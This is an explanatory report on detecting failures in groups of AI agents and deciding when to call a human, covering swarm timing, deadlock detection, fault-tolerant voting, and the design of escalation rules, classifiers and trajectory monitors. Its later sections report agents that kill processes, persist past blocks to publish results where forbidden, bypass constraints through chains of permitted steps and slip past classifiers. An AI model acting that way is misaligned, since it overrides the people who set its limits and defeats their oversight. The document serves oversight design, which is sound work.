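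A swarm can also do better when the operator waits before giving a command, an effect researchers call neglect benevolence. Robots that coordinate with their neighbours need time to settle after a command, and a new one may disrupt them before they do. *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* (Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues, 2014) defined the idea formally, and *Robust Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms* (Sycara, 2016) sets out the definition. Given the swarm's rules of motion, a measure of performance, a set of goal states and a single human input, a state is neglect benevolent if giving the input in that state makes performance worse. A system exhibits neglect benevolence if it has at least one such state. If the measure is time, let J(t) be the total time to reach the goal when the input comes at time t. Waiting is worthwhile if J(t) < J(0) for some t > 0.

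In one of Sycara's examples, an immediate command split the swarm and only four robots reached the goal, but all of them reached it when the command was delayed. In another, the best time for the command was 20.6 seconds, and 10.0 seconds was too early. Sycara also reports a proof that every stable linear time-invariant system (one that settles down and follows fixed, linear rules) exhibits neglect benevolence, and that a swarm can meet some deadlines only if the human input comes late. The proof shows only that such a system has some states in which waiting helps, and the operator still has to recognise them.

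*Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012) tested the idea by delaying communication. Each of 21 participants steered 40 simulated robots in search of 40 targets. One condition had no delay. In another, commands took 10 seconds to reach the robots, and the operator saw them as they had been 10 seconds earlier. A third had the same delays plus a display that predicted where the robots would be.

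| Average per participant | No delay | Delay | Delay with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 19.9 | 16.7 | 18.9 |
| Commands given | 27.8 | 17.8 | 18.9 |
| Connectivity of the swarm | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |

With a delay, participants gave fewer commands and the robots stayed better connected, which Walker and colleagues take as considerable support for neglect benevolence. But participants also found fewer targets, so better connectivity did not make up for the delay. The third condition is the most encouraging, because participants gave about a third fewer commands than with no delay and found only one fewer target. That difference was not statistically significant, though with 21 participants the study could easily have missed a real difference.

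In *Human-Robot Swarm Interaction with Limited Situational Awareness* (Kapellmann-Zafra, Salomons and colleagues, 2016), operators tried to gather 25 simulated robots into one cluster in an arena divided by walls. Without an operator, 42% of the robots ended up in the largest cluster. Most operators could see only what one robot at a time sensed. Untrained operators waited about 3 to 6 seconds before their first command and, over all their trials, did no significantly better than random commands. Experts waited 43 seconds on average, which let small clusters form first, and gathered 76% to 99% of the robots.

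Factors other than waiting may explain the experts' results. There were only three experts, all from the team that developed the system, and they also checked the robots' sensors more and moved the robots less. Participants with an hour's training waited 11.5 seconds and gathered 57% to 69%. Untrained participants who could see the whole arena waited equally long and gathered 90%. A good view of the swarm therefore seems to matter more than patience alone. In *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction*, Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015) found that people can learn to approximate the best timing, and that displays can help if they show the quantities on which the robots are converging.

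The strength of an intervention matters as well as its timing. Ashcraft, Goodrich and Crandall, in *Moderating Operator Influence in Human-Swarm Systems*, simulated a swarm, modelled on honeybees, choosing the best of several sites. Traps surrounded the best site, and a simulated operator kept attracting robots towards it. The swarm lost at most 21% of its robots when the attraction was weak, and at least 80% when it was strong.

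None of these experiments involved software agents, but the company could have a similar problem. If an engineer reassigns the work of 20 agents, output may drop for ten minutes while the agents load their new tasks. If she mistakes the drop for a new failure and reassigns the work again, the ten minutes start over. The company could measure how long output usually takes to recover and hold back alerts about low output for that long after each intervention. It should not hold back alerts about dangerous actions, and no delay should run past the latest useful moment.

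### Limits on steps, time and spending

An agent built on a language model can also fail while still replying to every heartbeat. It may repeat a command that will never work or keep searching for a file that doesn't exist. A limit on steps, time or spending stops the job and passes it to a person even if nothing has identified the fault.

The company can derive a step limit from its records. Suppose 900 of 1,000 repair jobs eventually succeed and the other 100 would run until stopped. Running a job for another 20 steps costs $2 in computing, and handing it to an engineer costs $30.

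| Steps taken | Jobs still running | Finish within 20 more steps | Average saving from 20 more steps | Cost of 20 more steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 200 | 80 | $12.00 | $2 |
| 40 | 120 | 15 | $3.75 | $2 |
| 60 | 105 | 5 | $1.43 | $2 |

The average saving from waiting another 20 steps is $30 times the share of running jobs that will finish in that time. This saving is larger than the cost of waiting at 20 and 40 steps and smaller at 60, so the company should stop jobs at 60 steps. It will then hand over 105 jobs, only five of which would have finished by themselves. With a limit of 20 steps, it would hand over 200 jobs, half of which would have finished.

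Recent studies of failure detection support such limits only indirectly, because they measured how well failures can be detected, not how much a limit saves or how much good work it interrupts. Failed runs tended to be longer in Naagarajan and Streif's comparison, but some successful jobs are also long, so the company should set separate limits for different kinds of job. A step limit would eventually stop loops like those in the tests by Solomon and colleagues, but it would not catch the short failed runs that Pathak and colleagues' detectors missed.

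The three limits catch different problems. An agent waiting for a tool that never responds takes no steps and spends almost nothing, so only a time limit will stop it. Spending can grow much faster than the number of steps, because a language model may reread the whole record of a job at each step. If every step adds 1,000 tokens to the record, a 10-step job involves reading 55,000 tokens and a 100-step job about 5 million, or about 92 times as many. The cost may rise less than that if the provider charges a lower rate for text the model has already processed.

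In a group, a limit on each agent isn't enough. An agent that reaches its limit may pass the job to another agent, which starts with a fresh allowance, and the job can pass through all 100 agents without a person finding out. The count of steps, time and money should therefore stay with the job when it moves between agents. Retries should also fit within the time the requesting agent will wait. If a job may make three attempts of ten minutes each but the requesting agent gives up after 20 minutes, the third attempt will do work that nobody is waiting for.

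## How does a system recognise deadlock and conflicting signals?

A limit on steps or time will eventually stop agents that are blocking one another, but the engineer still won't know which agent to free. A group of agents can get stuck in three ways, and each needs its own test.

In a deadlock, agents wait for one another. Suppose agent A at the invented company has locked the load balancer and needs the database, which agent B has locked. B needs the certificate store, which agent C has locked, and C needs the load balancer. In a livelock, agents stay busy but make no progress, like the two agents that keep undoing each other's configuration changes. In an unresolved disagreement, agents or people give incompatible reports or orders, and no rule settles which one counts. If one agent reports that a service is down and another that it is healthy, a third may never find out whether to restart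 it.

### The four conditions for deadlock

Coffman, Elphick and Shoshani (1971), in *System Deadlocks*, list four conditions that must all hold for a deadlock to occur:

- Mutual exclusion: each agent needs sole use of what it locks.
- Wait for: agents keep what they have while they wait for more.
- No preemption: nobody can take a resource from an agent before it has finished.
- Circular wait: there is a closed chain in which each agent holds something that the next one needs.

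In one illustration of deadlock, four lines of cars around a square each block the next, much as robotaxis blocked one another in San Francisco.

Removing any one condition prevents deadlock. An agent could request all its locks at once, though some would sit unused for long periods. It could release everything it holds whenever a lock is refused, which works only if its progress is easy to save and restore. Or every agent could request locks in the same fixed order, say load balancer, then database, then certificate store. Agent C would then have had to request the load balancer first, and would have waited for it without holding anything that B needed. A fixed order adds little overhead, but an agent that plans as it goes often doesn't know in advance which locks it will need.

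### Finding the cycle

A wait-for graph has an arrow from each waiting agent to the agent that holds what it needs. Here the arrows run from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A. If there is only one of each resource and every agent needs everything it has asked for, a cycle in the graph means a deadlock.

If every lock goes through one monitor, the monitor can draw the graph and look for cycles. But if each machine manages its own locks, no component has the whole graph, and combining reports from different moments can produce a cycle that never existed. Chandy, Misra and Haas (1983), in *Distributed Deadlock Detection*, solve this with short messages called probes. Each probe names the agent under investigation, the sender and the receiver. Suppose A, B and C run on separate machines:

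1. A is waiting for B, so A's machine sends the probe (A, A, B) to B's machine.
2. B is waiting too. Its machine records that A depends on B and sends (A, B, C) to C's machine.
3. C is also waiting, so its machine records that A depends on C and sends (A, C, A).
4. The probe has returned to A, so A is waiting for itself and is deadlocked.

If C had been working, its machine would have discarded the probe. The records stop a probe from circulating forever, because a machine ignores a second probe about A for the same agent. Chandy and colleagues show that the method finds every real deadlock and reports no false ones, provided messages arrive intact and in order, however slowly. The company therefore only has to choose how long an agent should wait before its machine sends a probe, and doesn't have to trade false alarms against misses.

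A cycle does not necessarily mean deadlock when an agent needs only one of several resources. If A can use either B's database or a copy that D holds, and D is still working, D may release the copy and free A. Chandy and colleagues give a separate method for this case, which reports a deadlock only if every agent that could free A is also stuck.

### Why language-model agents need other tests

The probe method assumes that a waiting agent is idle and that its machine has a record of what the agent is waiting for. An agent built on a language model may keep checking, send reminders or try something else while it waits, so its machine would count it as working and discard the probe. The agent may also be waiting for a reply that no lock records. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026) notes that earlier work on conversations among agents defines no common signal for showing each agent's state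 to the rest of the system.

The method also does not cover an agent that waits for another that is stuck in an endless loop. Chandy and colleagues excluded this case because no general procedure can determine whether a loop will finish.

Repetition is common in practice. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) classifies failures in seven frameworks, including MetaGPT, ChatDev and Magentic-One, using six expert annotators. Its dataset has since grown to more than 1,600 recorded runs, labelled by a language model that was 94% accurate against human experts. *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (Meiklejohn, 2026) reports that the frameworks failed 41% to 87% of the time. The most common failure was repeating steps, at 15.7%, and failing to recognise when to stop came third, at 12.4%. Not every repeated step is a livelock, but on these figures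 repetition seems a sensible place to start looking.

Some endless loops can be found in an agent's code before it runs. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scanned 6,549 agent projects and confirmed 68 such loops in 47 of them. One program kept calling its model as long as the model requested web searches, and added each request to a growing history. Most frameworks offer a step limit, but developers sometimes leave it out or place it where it doesn't cover the loop. The scan could not find agents that take valid but pointless steps, so tests that run while the agents work are also needed.

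*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests checking whether the last three outputs or file states are identical, whether the same error has appeared several times in a row, and whether a measure such as the share of passed tests has stopped improving. It also recommends a hard cap, typically 20 to 50 steps.

The first test would miss the company's livelock. If one agent keeps setting a port to 8080 and the other keeps changing it to 9090, the setting is never the same three times in a row. The monitor should therefore check whether the state has returned to any earlier value, ignoring details that always change, such as timestamps, because they would make every state look new. Comparing messages is less reliable, because a language model can word the same request differently each time. Repetition can also be harmless. An agent that asks every minute whether a database copy has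 finished is doing its job, as long as the amount of copied data is growing.

The company can set the threshold from its records. Suppose that of 1,000 jobs that ended well, 30 returned to an earlier state once, two returned twice and none returned three times (these figures are invented, like the others for the company below). A trigger that fires on the third return would have raised no false alarms in those jobs. But with 1,000 jobs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.3%.

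### How often do language models deadlock?

In the dining philosophers problem, a standard exercise in computer science, philosophers sit in a circle with one fork between each pair of neighbours. Each needs both adjacent forks to eat, so if they all pick up the fork on their left, nobody can eat. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) gave this problem to five language models, each tested in groups of five copies. At every step, a copy could take a fork, release its forks or wait. The table shows how often groups that could not exchange messages deadlocked or ran out of time, in 20 to 30 trials per condition.

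| Model | All act at once | Take turns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 60% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 0% |
| Random choices | 13% | 0% |

With so few trials, most of the differences between models could be chance, but the effect of the rules is much clearer. When Gemini's instructions told even-numbered philosophers to take the right fork first and odd-numbered ones the left, deadlock fell from 90% to 0%. Telling them to wait a random time before grabbing a fork also eliminated deadlock, but they ate only 0.28 meals per step, compared with 0.73. Three rounds of messages before each action also worked, but a single round hardly helped.

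When copies of Claude took turns, they failed mostly by waiting too much rather than by reaching a true deadlock. In the trials that ran out of time, no copy ever held two forks or released the one it had. Forks were still free in some of these standoffs, so a search for a cycle might find nothing, but a progress check would show that no copy was eating.

Adding agents at the company creates more opportunities for deadlock, because any two agents that need the same two locks can form a cycle. Deadlock among Gemini's copies did fall to 10% with ten philosophers, but around a single table the cycle has to include everyone.

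Newer models still deadlock. In a follow-up study, *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026), five philosophers took turns in random order for five rounds. Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.2 deadlocked in 10% of 30 trials, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 30% and GPT-5.4 in 53%. Mistral-Small 24B deadlocked in only 17% but never ate. It still scored close to the best models because most of the score came from avoiding deadlock. A company that judged its agents by how rarely they deadlock could likewise overrate agents that do no work.

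### When reports conflict

When two sensors disagree, the monitor first has to check whether the gap is larger than normal error. Suppose two programs measure how full a disk is, each with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. If their errors are independent, the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. A threshold of three standard deviations, or 4.2 points, would give a false alarm in about 0.3% of comparisons. If the gap is real, two readings aren't enough to tell which sensor is wrong, but adding a third is enough if no more than one sensor is faulty.

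Agents can also report opposite facts because they checked at different times. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) measures how often one agent overwrites a value that another has already read. The rate ranged from 0% when agents shared no changeable data to about 90–100% when they worked in a shared workspace.

*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case on a live server cluster in which one agent was repairing services that ran a bad software version while another was copying one of those services for a trial release. The copying agent read the version before the repair, and the repairing agent listed the services before the copy existed. Both reported success, but the trial release ended up on the bad version. The company should therefore record when each agent read a value, and have the agent read it again before acting on it or before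 anyone treats two reports as a conflict.

### Voting when some agents may report falsely

If a fresh reading doesn't settle the matter, the monitor can ask more agents and require a quorum, a minimum number of replies. Suppose it asks N agents whether a service is down, and up to f of them may report falsely because of a fault or an attack. Those f agents may also never reply, so the monitor has to be able to decide after N − f replies. But the silent agents may just be slow, in which case all f false reports could be among the replies. That leaves N − 2f true reports, which must outnumber the f false ones:

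N − 2f > f, so N ≥ 3f + 1

To tolerate one false reporter, the monitor needs four agents and has to wait for three replies, at least two of which will be true. With 100 agents, it can tolerate 33 false reporters if it waits for 67 replies. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) describes a system of this kind for keeping copies of a service consistent ("Byzantine" faults are arbitrary ones, including lies). Liskov's *From Viewstamped Replication to Byzantine Fault Tolerance* compares it with an earlier system that survives only crashes and needs 2f + 1 copies to tolerate f crashed copies.

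The bound assumes that no more than f agents are faulty, that nobody can forge another agent's reply and that the other agents follow the rules. Shared data or a shared model can break the first assumption by making many agents wrong at once. In *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, a blog post about Castro and Liskov's paper, muratbuffalo (2020) points out that even separately written programs may not fail independently, since developers tend to make similar mistakes.

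Language models can break the last assumption. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) found that prompted agents can fail to agree even when the group is well within the 3f + 1 bound. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026) tested whether groups of 4, 8 and 16 agents running on Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-14B could settle on a number. Larger groups agreed less often, and one disruptive agent was enough to make agreement collapse. Most failures were stalls, not agreement on a wrong number. Both models are small, but ordinary software can count votes, so there is little reason to have the agents negotiate the result.

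Weighting votes by stated confidence relies on faulty agents to report their confidence honestly, as *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) notes. Discussion can also hide a conflict. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting case in which criticism from other agents suppressed a correct minority view. This is another reason to collect votes before the agents see one another's answers.

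The company should choose in advance what the system does by default after a tie, such as leaving the service alone and voting again in two minutes. The same default should apply to any vote that falls short of the required majority, such as a 60–40 split when the company requires 67 matching votes out of 100.

### When two people give incompatible orders

Suppose one engineer freezes all changes on the payments servers while she investigates an outage, and her colleague orders an urgent security patch on every server. Both orders are legitimate, but the agents can't obey both on the payments servers. Following the later order by default would be risky, because the colleague may not know about the freeze.

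The monitor can detect conflicting orders by comparing each new order with those still in force. Two orders conflict if they would require the same server to be in different states at the same time. The agents can patch the other servers, leave the payments servers frozen and show both engineers the two orders together. Pausing is usually better in the meantime, but stopping halfway through a database migration could do more damage than finishing it. The company should name one person who decides if the engineers can't agree.

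### Which conflicts the system should settle itself

Agents can settle a conflict themselves when either outcome is acceptable and the losing agent can try again. There are three common methods. A priority rule lets the more urgent job go first. Random back-off makes each agent wait a random time before retrying. If two agents each choose one of ten starting times at random, they have a 1 in 10 chance of colliding and a 1 in 1,000 chance of colliding three times in a row. Rollback undoes one agent's work to release its locks.

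For rollback, Coffman and colleagues describe a method that assigns a penalty to taking back each resource and looks for the way to break the deadlock with the lowest penalty. If A has done two minutes of work, B has done 40 and C has sent emails to customers, the monitor should roll back A. They note that the penalty can be effectively infinite when taking a resource back would destroy progress.

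That problem is more serious for agents that change live systems. When Lyu and colleagues made agents hold locks until they finished, the agents deadlocked 0.81 times per trial on ten tasks designed to cause conflicts, and ran only 4% faster than agents running one at a time. Rolling back an agent did not automatically reverse its changes to the cluster. Their own system fixes the order of precedence at the start and has each tool register a way to undo a change before making it. It also notifies agents of changes that may affect their plans, but only in one direction. If notifications went both ways, two agents could keep revising their plans in response to each other, creating another livelock. The system ran 1.4 times as fast as one agent at a time, with correctness within 5%.

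A person should resolve conflicts about goals, authority or irreversible acts. A priority rule can determine which of two patches goes first, but not whether the payments service should stay up with a known security hole. When two engineers give conflicting orders, the question is who has authority, and random back-off would settle it by chance. But a deadlock that involves an irreversible act doesn't always need a person, because the monitor may be able to roll back a different agent in the cycle.

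### When to stop trying and call someone

For the remaining conflicts, the company needs a rule for how long to keep trying. The monitor should call an engineer as soon as any of these is true:

- The conflict is about goals, authority or an act that nobody can undo.
- Another automatic attempt would end after the latest useful moment for a call.
- Another attempt would cost more than it is likely to save.

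The last condition combines the number of failed attempts with the stakes. Let s be the chance that the next attempt works, given how many have failed, and m the minutes it takes. Let r be the cost of interrupting an engineer, h the minutes she needs to resolve the conflict and d the loss for each minute that it continues, with both costs in minutes of engineers' time. Another attempt is worthwhile if

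s × (r + d × h) > d × m

The left side is the average saving from not needing the engineer, and the right side is the loss during the attempt.

Suppose A, B and C deadlock at 03:30. Each automatic attempt to clear it rolls back one agent and takes 4 minutes. Waking an engineer counts as a loss of 20 minutes, and she needs 15 minutes to resolve the conflict. In past deadlocks the first attempt worked 80% of the time, the second 20% and the third 5%. The table compares a deadlock that only delays some patching (d = 0.5) with one that has taken down a customer-facing service (d = 10).

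| Attempt | Saving, d = 0.5 | Cost, d = 0.5 | Saving, d = 10 | Cost, d = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 22 | 2 | 136 | 40 |
| Second | 5.5 | 2 | 34 | 40 |
| Third | 1.4 | 2 | 8.5 | 40 |

If only patching is delayed, the monitor should try twice and call the engineer at 03:38. If the customer service is down, it should try once and call her at 03:34. The monitor should also make fewer attempts when time is short. If the patching deadlock began at 03:44 and the latest useful moment was 03:50, a second attempt would end too late, at 03:52, so the monitor should call her at 03:48, after the first fails.

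The monitor should count failed attempts per conflict, not per agent. Otherwise it could roll back A, clear the deadlock, and restart the count from zero when A requests the same locks ten minutes later. If another deadlock occurs over the same locks within an hour, the monitor should treat the earlier attempt as a failure.

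## When should an attempted constraint violation bring in a human?

A constraint is a limit that agents must respect whatever their goals. Suppose the invented company forbids its agents from deleting backups and requires every disk to stay below 90% full. An agent that deletes a backup has completed a violation. If it issues the command but the storage system rejects it, the agent has made a blocked attempt. If a disk is 87% full and still filling, it is approaching the limit, but no agent has broken a rule.

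A completed violation always needs a person, because someone has to repair the damage and find out what else the agent did. A blocked attempt or a near approach leaves nothing to repair, so whether to call an engineer depends on what might happen next.

Some attempted violations fail only by luck. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that, after its commands kept hanging, tried to kill every process it had permission to kill on its pod, but the command timed out. OpenAI lists this among its low-severity incidents, perhaps because the damage would have stayed within one pod. The company should still judge such an attempt by what it would have done, because a timeout stopped it rather than a safeguard.

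### What a single attempt shows

A block stops one action, but the agent still has the same goal and may try again. OpenAI reports that its earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, while a newer model built for long tasks often kept trying. In one internal evaluation, it kept trying for an hour before publishing its results somewhere its instructions did not allow. An alert at the first sign of trouble could have given a person most of that hour to step in.

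Persistence matters because blocks are imperfect. As described earlier, the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode let through 17% of real dangerous actions. If attempts were independent, an agent that tried three times would have a 43% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.83³). The test included only 52 dangerous actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%, and the chance of success over three attempts anywhere from about 25% to 66%. Real attempts are not independent, although the classifier may reach a different verdict when the agent tries a different route to the same result.

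The main argument against calling someone at the first attempt is that most blocks are mistakes. If 10 of the company's 10,000 daily actions are dangerous and its classifier performs like Anthropic's, it will block about 8 of them along with 40 harmless ones. An engineer who answered every block would find nothing wrong five times out of six. Such reviews are also expensive. The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an opinion piece by a software executive, cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70–75% of the variable running costs of a bank's customer-service agent.

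A correctly blocked action may still have an innocent cause. Anthropic lists four reasons an agent might attempt something dangerous: it is too eager to help, it misunderstands what its action will affect, hidden instructions in a file or web page have hijacked it, or it is pursuing a goal of its own (which Anthropic says it does not currently see in practice). The blocked command can look the same in all four cases. An honest mistake usually needs only a correction, but after a hijacking someone has to check everything the agent has touched since.

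Sometimes the rule is unclear. One user in Anthropic's incident log asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent started deleting branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the local copies. Such ambiguity also causes misses. In most of the misses Anthropic's engineers examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had consented to. If several of the company's agents run into the same rule during ordinary work, an engineer should probably rewrite the rule instead of reviewing each attempt.

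### Severity classes and attempt counts

The cost rule can weigh these arguments against each other. Let g be the chance that the blocked action was really dangerous, r the chance that the agent will try again, m the chance that the next attempt gets through, and L the loss if it does. Calling an engineer is worthwhile if

g × r × m × L > cost of a review

The table uses a five-minute review and a miss rate of 17%. The other figures are invented, as are all the figures for the company in this section.

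| Blocks so far | Really dangerous (g) | Will try again (r) | Call if the loss would exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 50% | 294 minutes |
| 2 | 50% | 70% | 84 minutes |
| 3 | 80% | 90% | 41 minutes |

A mistaken deletion that would waste 10,000 minutes justifies calling a human at the first attempt, and an error that would waste 100 minutes justifies it at the second. A mistaken restart that would waste 20 minutes doesn't justify a call even after the third attempt. The formula accounts for only the next attempt, so it understates the danger from an agent that keeps trying.

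Engineers can't estimate these chances afresh for every block, so the company needs a few classes with fixed counts:

| Class | Examples | Response to a blocked attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Deleting backups, turning off logging, using another job's credentials | Stop the agent and call an engineer at the first attempt |
| Serious | Changing another team's servers, skipping a test before a release | Let the agent look for another way, then pause it and call at the second attempt in a day |
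| Minor | Installing a program that is not on the approved list | Let the agent look for another way, and report the third attempt in a day during working hours |

Turning off logging belongs in the critical class because it makes later violations harder to detect, even though it destroys nothing by itself. In the formula, it raises m for everything the agent does afterwards.

Waiting for more attempts before calling a human removes most of the false calls. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, each agent averages 0.4 false blocks a day. If the mistakes are independent, calling at an agent's second block in a day would reduce the 40 daily false calls to about 6, and calling at the third would reduce them to fewer than one. The system can still call a human at the first attempt to cross a critical boundary if such boundaries are few and clearly defined. If one false block in 20 involves a critical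 boundary, this produces two false calls a day.

*Template*, a fill-in escalation matrix for AI agents, makes a similar distinction through response times. It puts an attempt at a prohibited action in the top severity class and allows 15 minutes for a response, while a low-confidence recommendation can wait four hours for a reviewer.

By contrast, Claude Code's limits of three blocks in a row or 20 in a session apply to every kind of denial. The session limit catches agents whose blocked attempts are scattered among permitted actions. These limits suit a tool whose users want few interruptions, and Anthropic says a false block usually leads to only one retry. In a separate test, the full classifier let through 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data elsewhere. Anthropic warns that auto mode does not replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure, which would include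 the company's live servers.

The company should also count attempts per boundary as well as per agent. If five agents each try once to delete the same backup, none of them reaches a count of two, but they may all be following the same bad instruction.

### Measuring the distance to a limit

When a disk is filling up, the monitor can act before any agent attempts a violation, but it needs a measure of how close the system is to breaking a rule. Signal temporal logic is a notation for rules about quantities that change over time, such as "disk usage always stays below 90%". It assigns each rule a number called its robustness. In *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026), a positive value means the signal satisfies the rule, a negative value means the signal violates it, and zero is inconclusive. The size of the number is the margin by which the signal satisfies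 or violates the rule.

For a rule that must always hold, robustness is the smallest margin at any moment. If a disk must stay below 90% full and its usage goes from 70% to 82% to 87%, the margins are 20, 8 and 3 points, so the robustness is 3. If usage then reaches 92%, the robustness falls to −2. For a rule that has to hold only once, robustness is the largest margin. Suppose a restarted server must answer a request in under 200 milliseconds at some point during its first ten minutes. Response times of 450, 260 and 180 milliseconds give margins of −250, −60 and 20, so the robustness is 20. When two rules must both hold, the monitor uses the smaller of their robustness values, and when either is enough, it uses the larger.

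Before the ten minutes are over, the final value is unknown, but *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2015) computes the range in which it must lie. Here the range runs from −60, the server's best margin after the first two readings, to +200, the margin if a response took no time. If the whole range fell below zero, the server would be certain to break the rule, and the monitor could call an engineer without waiting for the deadline. The monitor doesn't always have to store the whole run. For one nested rule, the paper shows that two stored numbers are enough.

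A margin of 3 percentage points and a margin of 20 milliseconds aren't comparable, so an engineer has to put them on a common scale before the monitor takes the smaller one. Robustness also doesn't measure how quickly a margin is shrinking. A disk with a margin of 3 percentage points may cross its limit in three days or in three minutes. *RTAMT* (2025), which describes software for this kind of monitoring, mentions a related measure called time robustness, based on how far a signal would have to shift in time.

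### When a person would be too slow

The right threshold for an approach depends on how fast the system can reach the limit and how long the response takes. Take a drone that flies at 10 metres per second towards a wall and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. If v is its speed, t the delay before it brakes and a its braking rate, it needs

distance = v × t + v² / (2a)

At 10 metres per second, a drone that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 10²/(2 × 5), or 10 metres, to stop. If it takes one second to detect the wall and react, it travels another 10 metres, for a total of 20. If it must then wait 8 more seconds for a person to respond before braking, it travels another 80 metres, for a total of 100.

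If the drone's sensors can detect a wall only 60 metres away, no threshold would give a person enough time to respond, so the drone has to brake by itself and report afterwards. If the sensors reach 150 metres, the drone can alert a person at 100 metres or earlier, but it should still brake at 20 metres if nobody has answered.

The same calculation works for money. Suppose the company's agents are allowed to spend $500 a night on extra cloud servers, and an engineer might take 40 minutes to respond. If the agents spend $2 a minute, they will spend another $80 in that time, so the monitor should call her when they reach $420. But if a faulty agent starts servers that cost $50 a minute, it will spend $2,000 before she responds, which is four times the budget. In that case, the monitor has to stop new spending before calling her.

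An automatic stop should therefore come first wherever the system could use up its normal margin faster than a person can respond. Many software constraints have no margin. For example, one command can delete an entire backup, so intervening is useful only before the command runs. A person can intervene first when the change is slow, such as a disk filling over several days.

### Handing control to something simpler

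Stopping is not always safe. A fixed-wing aircraft, unlike a drone with rotors, can't hover, so something has to keep flying it. The Simplex architecture, originally a way to test new controllers on safety-critical systems, provides a replacement controller. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes three components: a high-performance controller that does the normal work without a safety guarantee, a simple, safe controller that handles dangerous situations, and a monitor that decides which of the two is in charge.

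The safety controller in Auto GCAS, an automatic ground-collision avoidance system, is just a predefined manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls up (*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, 2021). It can't complete a mission, but engineers can check one manoeuvre far more thoroughly than everything the main controller might do.

The monitor has to switch to the safe controller while that controller can still keep the system safe. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) distinguishes admissible states, which satisfy every safety constraint, from recoverable states, where the safe controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. A drone flying at 10 metres per second towards a wall 5 metres away is in an admissible state because it hasn't hit anything, but the state isn't recoverable because the drone needs at least 10 metres to stop.

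A common method is to switch before the system can leave the recoverable states, with a margin equal to the furthest it can move between two checks. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the drone moves 1 metre between checks. With the one-second delay, the drone needs 20 metres to stop, so the monitor should switch at 21 metres.

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the safety guarantee holds only if the safe controller and the monitor both work correctly in every cycle. The original design protects only against faults in the complex controller. Proving that a safe controller works can also be difficult. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) replace that proof with checks made while the system runs, and prove that the resulting design is safe. In one case study, it prevented collisions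 in groups of F-16 aircraft even though the neural networks in control occasionally gave unsafe commands.

At the company, the safe controller could be a short script that sends traffic only to servers with the last approved configuration and changes nothing else. It would take over if an agent's next action would leave too few healthy servers or no recent snapshot to restore. No equation predicts a server cluster's behavior as reliably as the braking formula predicts a drone's, so this precaution is sensible but doesn't prove the system is safe. It does let the engineer investigate while the service keeps running.

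### When every step is allowed

A monitor that judges actions one at a time can miss a violation even if it judges each one correctly. Suppose an agent at the company needs disk space. It shortens how long the storage system keeps old backups, which it has permission to do, and then makes a new backup. The storage system deletes the old ones. But the database became corrupted the day before, so the only remaining backup contains corrupted data. The company has lost every usable backup, although the agent never issued a command to delete one.

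OpenAI found the same weakness in its own controls during limited internal use of the long-running model. Individual steps could look acceptable while the sequence led to an outcome nobody would have approved. OpenAI paused access and built a monitor that checks everything the model has done so far in a session for signs that it is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. When the monitor finds such signs, it can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews the work and can let the model continue if the alarm was false.

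OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. It reports that the safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions than before and that the ones they missed were all low severity. But it did not publish the number of cases or any detection or false-alarm rate, so outsiders cannot tell whether the safeguards caught most of the misaligned actions. OpenAI also notes that a replayed run does not always repeat the original misbehaviour, partly because it could not reconstruct the environments perfectly.

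The replays came from failures that OpenAI already knew about, so they are weak evidence about new ones. They also provide little evidence about false alarms, because OpenAI chose situations in which something had gone wrong. The first version of the system was deliberately conservative, and OpenAI has since tuned it to reduce unnecessary interruptions, which suggests that false alarms were a nuisance. OpenAI reports seeing no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored access, but its account does not cover the attack that its agents made that month on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

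A trajectory monitor may also detect a pattern only after the harmful step. The company should keep blocking commands that are dangerous on their own and have the monitor check the history before any step that makes a result permanent. In the backup example, that would be just before the storage system removes the old copies.

When one agent delegates a task to another in Claude Code, its instruction takes the place of a user's message, so the task looks fully authorised. Anthropic therefore runs the classifier at delegation, when it can still identify the task as the first agent's own idea. The classifier runs again on the second agent's full history when the work comes back, in case something that agent read had hijacked it. The first check can block the task, but the second only attaches a warning to the results.

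### When several agents break a limit together

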